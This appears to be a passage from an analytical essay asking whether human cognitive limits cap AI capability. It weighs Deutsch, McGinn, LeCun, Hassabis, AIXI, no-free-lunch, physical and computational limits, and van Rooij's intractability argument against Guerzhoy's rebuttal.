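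Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from running a program to understanding something. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* uses the example of the Ackermann function, whose values grow extraordinarily fast. With an endless notebook and endless time, the commenter could work out a large value by following the rules, but that would have little to do with understanding the result. Computational universality guarantees only that people could carry out the steps, so Deutsch needs the further premise that a mind able to create explanations at all can eventually reach every explanation.

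He defends that premise by arguing that anyone who says a problem is beyond human understanding should explain why, and that the explanations so far have been bad. He grants that no experiment could refute his view. His argument is a good reason to keep working on hard problems, but it doesn't prove that people can solve them all.

The philosopher Colin McGinn offered an explanation of the kind Deutsch asks for. In 1989 he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. He argued that human minds are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness. In his view, we observe consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through our senses, and the concepts we form from either source can never let us understand the link.

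Even if McGinn is right, a machine would share this limit only if it formed concepts the way people do. A machine built differently might understand things people never could. McGinn's view of people is humbler than Deutsch's and leaves more room for machines to surpass them.

### What "only" speed and memory can mean

Suppose someone tries to colour the whole numbers from 1 upwards red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (3² + 4² = 5²), is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A supercomputer produced the 200-terabyte proof in about two days. A person reading 250 words (about 1,500 characters) a minute, without ever sleeping, would need about 250,000 years to read that much text.

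Each step of the proof is simple, so by Deutsch's standard people lack only the time to follow it, though no one will ever read it through. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, suggests a stricter standard, under which people can't learn something if it would take an average person more than 120 years, a generous estimate of a lifetime.

Deutsch could reply that this proof explains very little, since it mostly works through a vast number of cases, and that people understand well enough why they should trust it. That seems fair for this proof. But an explanation could have too many connected parts for anyone to keep in mind. One LessWrong commenter argues that limited memory therefore limits which theories a person can consider. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. Another commenter answers that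 the understanding then belongs to the person and the pencil together.

Patel doubts that people can easily expand the brain's speed and memory. He also asks whether everyone can explain what the cleverest people can, given that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey. Deutsch says those adults could learn quantum computing if they first learned a great deal of the surrounding culture, unless they have brain damage. He may be right, but if universality allows such large differences between people, it also allows much larger ones between people and machines.

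A person with enough added hardware would be partly a machine. So Deutsch's conclusion is that machines can't outdo people with machines built into them, which doesn't limit how far AI could exceed an ordinary brain. Universality would imply a human ceiling only if we defined capability to exclude speed and memory, but both affect which tasks a system can finish.

AI also doesn't have to be universal to surpass people at valuable work. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch sees human thinking as mainly about choosing one's own motivations. An AI that proves theorems people have chosen for it may not be a thinker in his sense, but it can still prove theorems that no person has proved.

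### Whether people are general at all

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people mistakenly think their own intelligence is general because the problems they can think of are the ones they can handle. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes him as saying that "there's a lot of problems that we cannot imagine".

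Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but he calls the brain general because, with enough time, memory and data, a system built like it could learn anything computable. LeCun had said that people are terrible at chess because they can't remember enough positions to search through them. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

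In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues published *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that even if the brain is roughly a general-purpose computer, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

A rough calculation supports the view that the human brain is a specialist, but it applies to machines too. Take a task with n yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer. There are 2ⁿ combinations of inputs, so a task with no pattern takes 2ⁿ bits to store. A brain with 10¹⁵ synapses, each holding just under 5 bits, has room for such a task with 52 inputs but not with 53. The optic nerve alone carries inputs on about a million fibres. Lloyd's ultimate laptop, with 2 × 10³¹ bits of memory in one kilogram, would run out of room at 104 inputs. Every physical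 system is a specialist by this standard, so the standard can't show how a machine would compare with a person on tasks that do have patterns.

LeCun has also described a task that he says no human could learn. In his example, a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. The child would never learn to see properly, because the visual cortex expects neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the image. This shows that the visual cortex is specialised, but people could still solve the problem another way. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, so engineers could use the signals to work out the original order and build a device to restore it. This ability to find another solution is the kind of generality Hassabis and Deutsch have in mind.

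Yampolskiy quotes further examples from François Chollet. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points by eye. But when psychologists asked them to find the longest route, they did worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. People also can't picture four dimensions. Chollet calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense, and sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper bound.

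Goldfeder and colleagues want AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important, including useful tasks that people can't do at all. They disagree with Hassabis about what "general" should mean and whether generality is a good research target, but neither side argued that human limits set a ceiling on AI.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same idea. He argues that a mind can't be the best at everything, because design always involves trade-offs. Since every physical quantity seems to be finite, he expects intelligence to be finite too, and he asks what evidence we have that the limit isn't us. Chess programs were already strong evidence of that in 2017. His own account of intelligence also makes it unlikely that humans are the limit. He thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities, each with its own limit, so people could be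 at the maximum only if all those limits happened to fall at the human level. At least one evidently doesn't, because by his account a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns.

### No free lunch, and the best possible learner

Kelly's point about trade-offs has a mathematical counterpart. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose someone sees three of four cards, each red or black, and has to guess the colour of the fourth. If all 16 arrangements are equally likely, every way of guessing is right half the time, even if the first three are all red.

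Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against the idea of a fully general AI. A system that divided finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each, so a specialist would beat it. But the theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, and most possible problems have no pattern. Chollet points out that the problems people meet in this universe are a very special selection. The theorem would put people and machines on the same level only if the problems that matter were spread evenly over all possible problems.

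Strictly speaking, an AI able to choose among many algorithms would still be subject to the theorem, contrary to Yampolskiy's claim, because choosing is part of its method too. But a data centre has room for a separate specialist program for each of thousands of tasks, which is more than a human skull can hold.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, starts from the opposite assumption, that simple worlds are more likely than complicated ones. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, treat it as the upper limit of machine intelligence. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate. Before it has observed anything, it gives each world a weight of

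2^(−K)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that world. A world whose program is 10 bits longer therefore begins with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI raises or lowers the weights as it makes observations, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward over the long run.

Hutter and Shane Legg also use these weights to define intelligence. They score an agent by multiplying the reward it can expect in each of these worlds by that world's weight, then adding up the results. No agent can score higher than AIXI, though a specialised program might beat it on a particular set of tests.

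Nobody can build AIXI. Finding the weights requires determining which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and Turing proved that no program can do this in general. Programs can approximate AIXI, but there are 2ⁿ programs of n bits, so a brute-force approximation takes about 1,000 times as much computation to allow for worlds whose programs are 10 bits longer.

AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent, is an upper bound on the performance of both people and machines, and its definition gives the human level no special status. In theory, approximations of AIXI keep improving with more computing power. But even AIXI would guess only about half of fair coin tosses correctly, no better than a child would. Some tasks therefore have a limit that is the same for people and machines because it comes from the task itself.

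### Limits that come with the problem

Besides the limits that physics places on computers, Genewein and colleagues list several others that would bind a superintelligence. Some events can't be hurried, moving matter takes time and energy, measurements are never complete or exact, some problems take too much computation, and some questions are logically undecidable. These limits apply to people too, so AI couldn't do much better than people wherever people are already close to the limit. How close people are varies a great deal from task to task.

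In noughts and crosses, they have reached it, and even AIXI could only draw against a careful adult.

A weather forecast starts from measurements with small errors that grow over time. If the errors double every day and a half, measuring the atmosphere ten times as accurately extends useful forecasts by about five days. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that such gains run out because errors on smaller scales grow faster, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. Weather services, using supercomputers and increasingly AI, already produce useful forecasts about ten days ahead, so on these figures a superintelligence could add only a few days.

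The two-week limit on weather forecasts is an estimate. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead from an AI weather model by adjusting its starting conditions. They chose the adjustments using the weather that followed, which forecasters cannot know in advance, but the result suggests that better measurements may improve forecasts more than meteorologists thought.

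In medicine, the limit can be the time that trials take. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. An AI that had designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days. A trial of five-year survival takes at least five years. Kelly argues more generally that experiments on living things take calendar time because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

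About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. An AI that could tell which ones would work might save many years by reducing the number of trials, even if each trial took just as long. There is much more room to cut the number of trials than to speed up each one, because people already run single trials nearly as fast as possible.

Simulation might replace some experiments. Kelly points out that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, but often the missing details don't matter. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring almost everything about the Moon except its motion. Nobody knows how much of biology would allow similar shortcuts.

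Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that hardly anyone has studied how difficult particular technologies would be for very capable AI. It proposes that researchers pick a technology, specify the number and abilities of the AI workers, and estimate how long they would need. Epoch AI found only one public example, in which Damon Binder estimated that an economy with abundant robot labour could double its solar power in weeks.

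Genewein and colleagues explain that the known limits on computation often apply to the worst case, and that a program may do far better on the cases that come up in practice. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the aim is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and each further city multiplies the number by 20 or more. Yet in 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points and proved that none was shorter.

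Some of these limits are also unproved. Most experts believe no fast method can solve every travelling salesman problem, but nobody has proved it. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Mathematicians can roughly measure their progress toward the limits of logic by the size of the Turing machines whose behaviour they can work out. A Turing machine is a very simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and its size is its number of internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration finished working out which two-symbol machines with five states ever stop when started on a blank tape. Other mathematicians have designed a machine with 745 states whose behaviour the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle, assuming the axioms are consistent. An AI that used the same axioms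 would therefore reach its limit somewhere between six and 745 states, which could be far beyond the 2024 result.

Deutsch doesn't think undecidability would stop anyone from understanding the world. If a law of physics contained a function nobody could compute, physicists could still write the function down and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions, and so would any machine.

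### Arguments that put the limit at or below the human level

Two recent arguments put the limit much lower. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that building systems with humanlike or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning the work grows too fast for any computer to keep up. They regard any AI system built in the near future as at best a decoy, and they want scientists to use AI to develop theories of the mind.

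They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves as a person might slightly more often than chance would predict. They then compare her task with a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable:

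1. Someone can draw samples of questions and yes-or-no answers from some source. Either a short program can predict every answer, or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to decide which of these is true.
2. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient method, she could run it on the samples and check whether the program it found beat chance.
3. She would then have an efficient way to solve the intractable problem, so she can't have an efficient method.

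Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. Dr Ingenia's method only needs to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to samples from almost any source. It could work well on people and still fail on data scrambled with a secret code.

The same reasoning would also rule out tasks that computers have already learned. Guerzhoy points out that the mathematics would be unchanged if human behaviour were replaced with the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Learning to recognise those pictures would then be intractable too, yet computers learned to do it years ago. The reasoning would even imply that no computer can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

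Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, describes the result more modestly, as showing that learning a model of human cognition from examples is intractable *without additional assumptions* about the class of models. Learning methods do make such assumptions. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure that suited natural images. Van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved that human-level AI is impossible, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it can be built, and he accepts that nobody may ever find assumptions that suit human thought.

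To complete their argument, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the sources that are hard to learn. One possible argument is that people can carry out algorithms, including ones that scramble information. Guerzhoy replies that people can't do much of this in their heads, and that failing to predict a message in a secret code would not be interesting. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that their theorem is about how the work grows as situations become more complicated, so success at today's scale doesn't refute it. Even so, that success makes their missing premise harder to believe.

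A human ceiling on AI capability would also require that AI can become highly capable only by learning to behave like people. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample because it learned Go without human games.

In *The Asymptotic Intelligence Thesis* (2025), the neurosurgeon Jeffrey Arle argues that intelligence flattens towards a ceiling. The novelist Hugh Howey's blog post *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?* had already put forward a popular version of the idea. Some ceiling is quite likely, since AI runs on finite matter and energy. But a curve can flatten at any height, and Ord notes that AI might level off many orders of magnitude above where it began. Arle's thesis therefore needs separate evidence that the ceiling is near the human level.

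The early part of the curve reveals little about where the ceiling is. In Ord's equation for growth towards a ceiling K, the growth rate of capability A is k(1 − A/K). When A is 1, a ceiling of 100 slows growth by 1 per cent, and a ceiling of 10,000 slows it by 0.01 per cent. No current measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish the two, so even if progress followed this curve perfectly, the ceiling would remain unknown until growth had slowed noticeably.

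A commenter on Howey's post gives chess as an example, saying that even supercomputers haven't kept improving at it endlessly. Chess does have a ceiling, because nobody can beat a perfect player, but programs already play far better than any human has.
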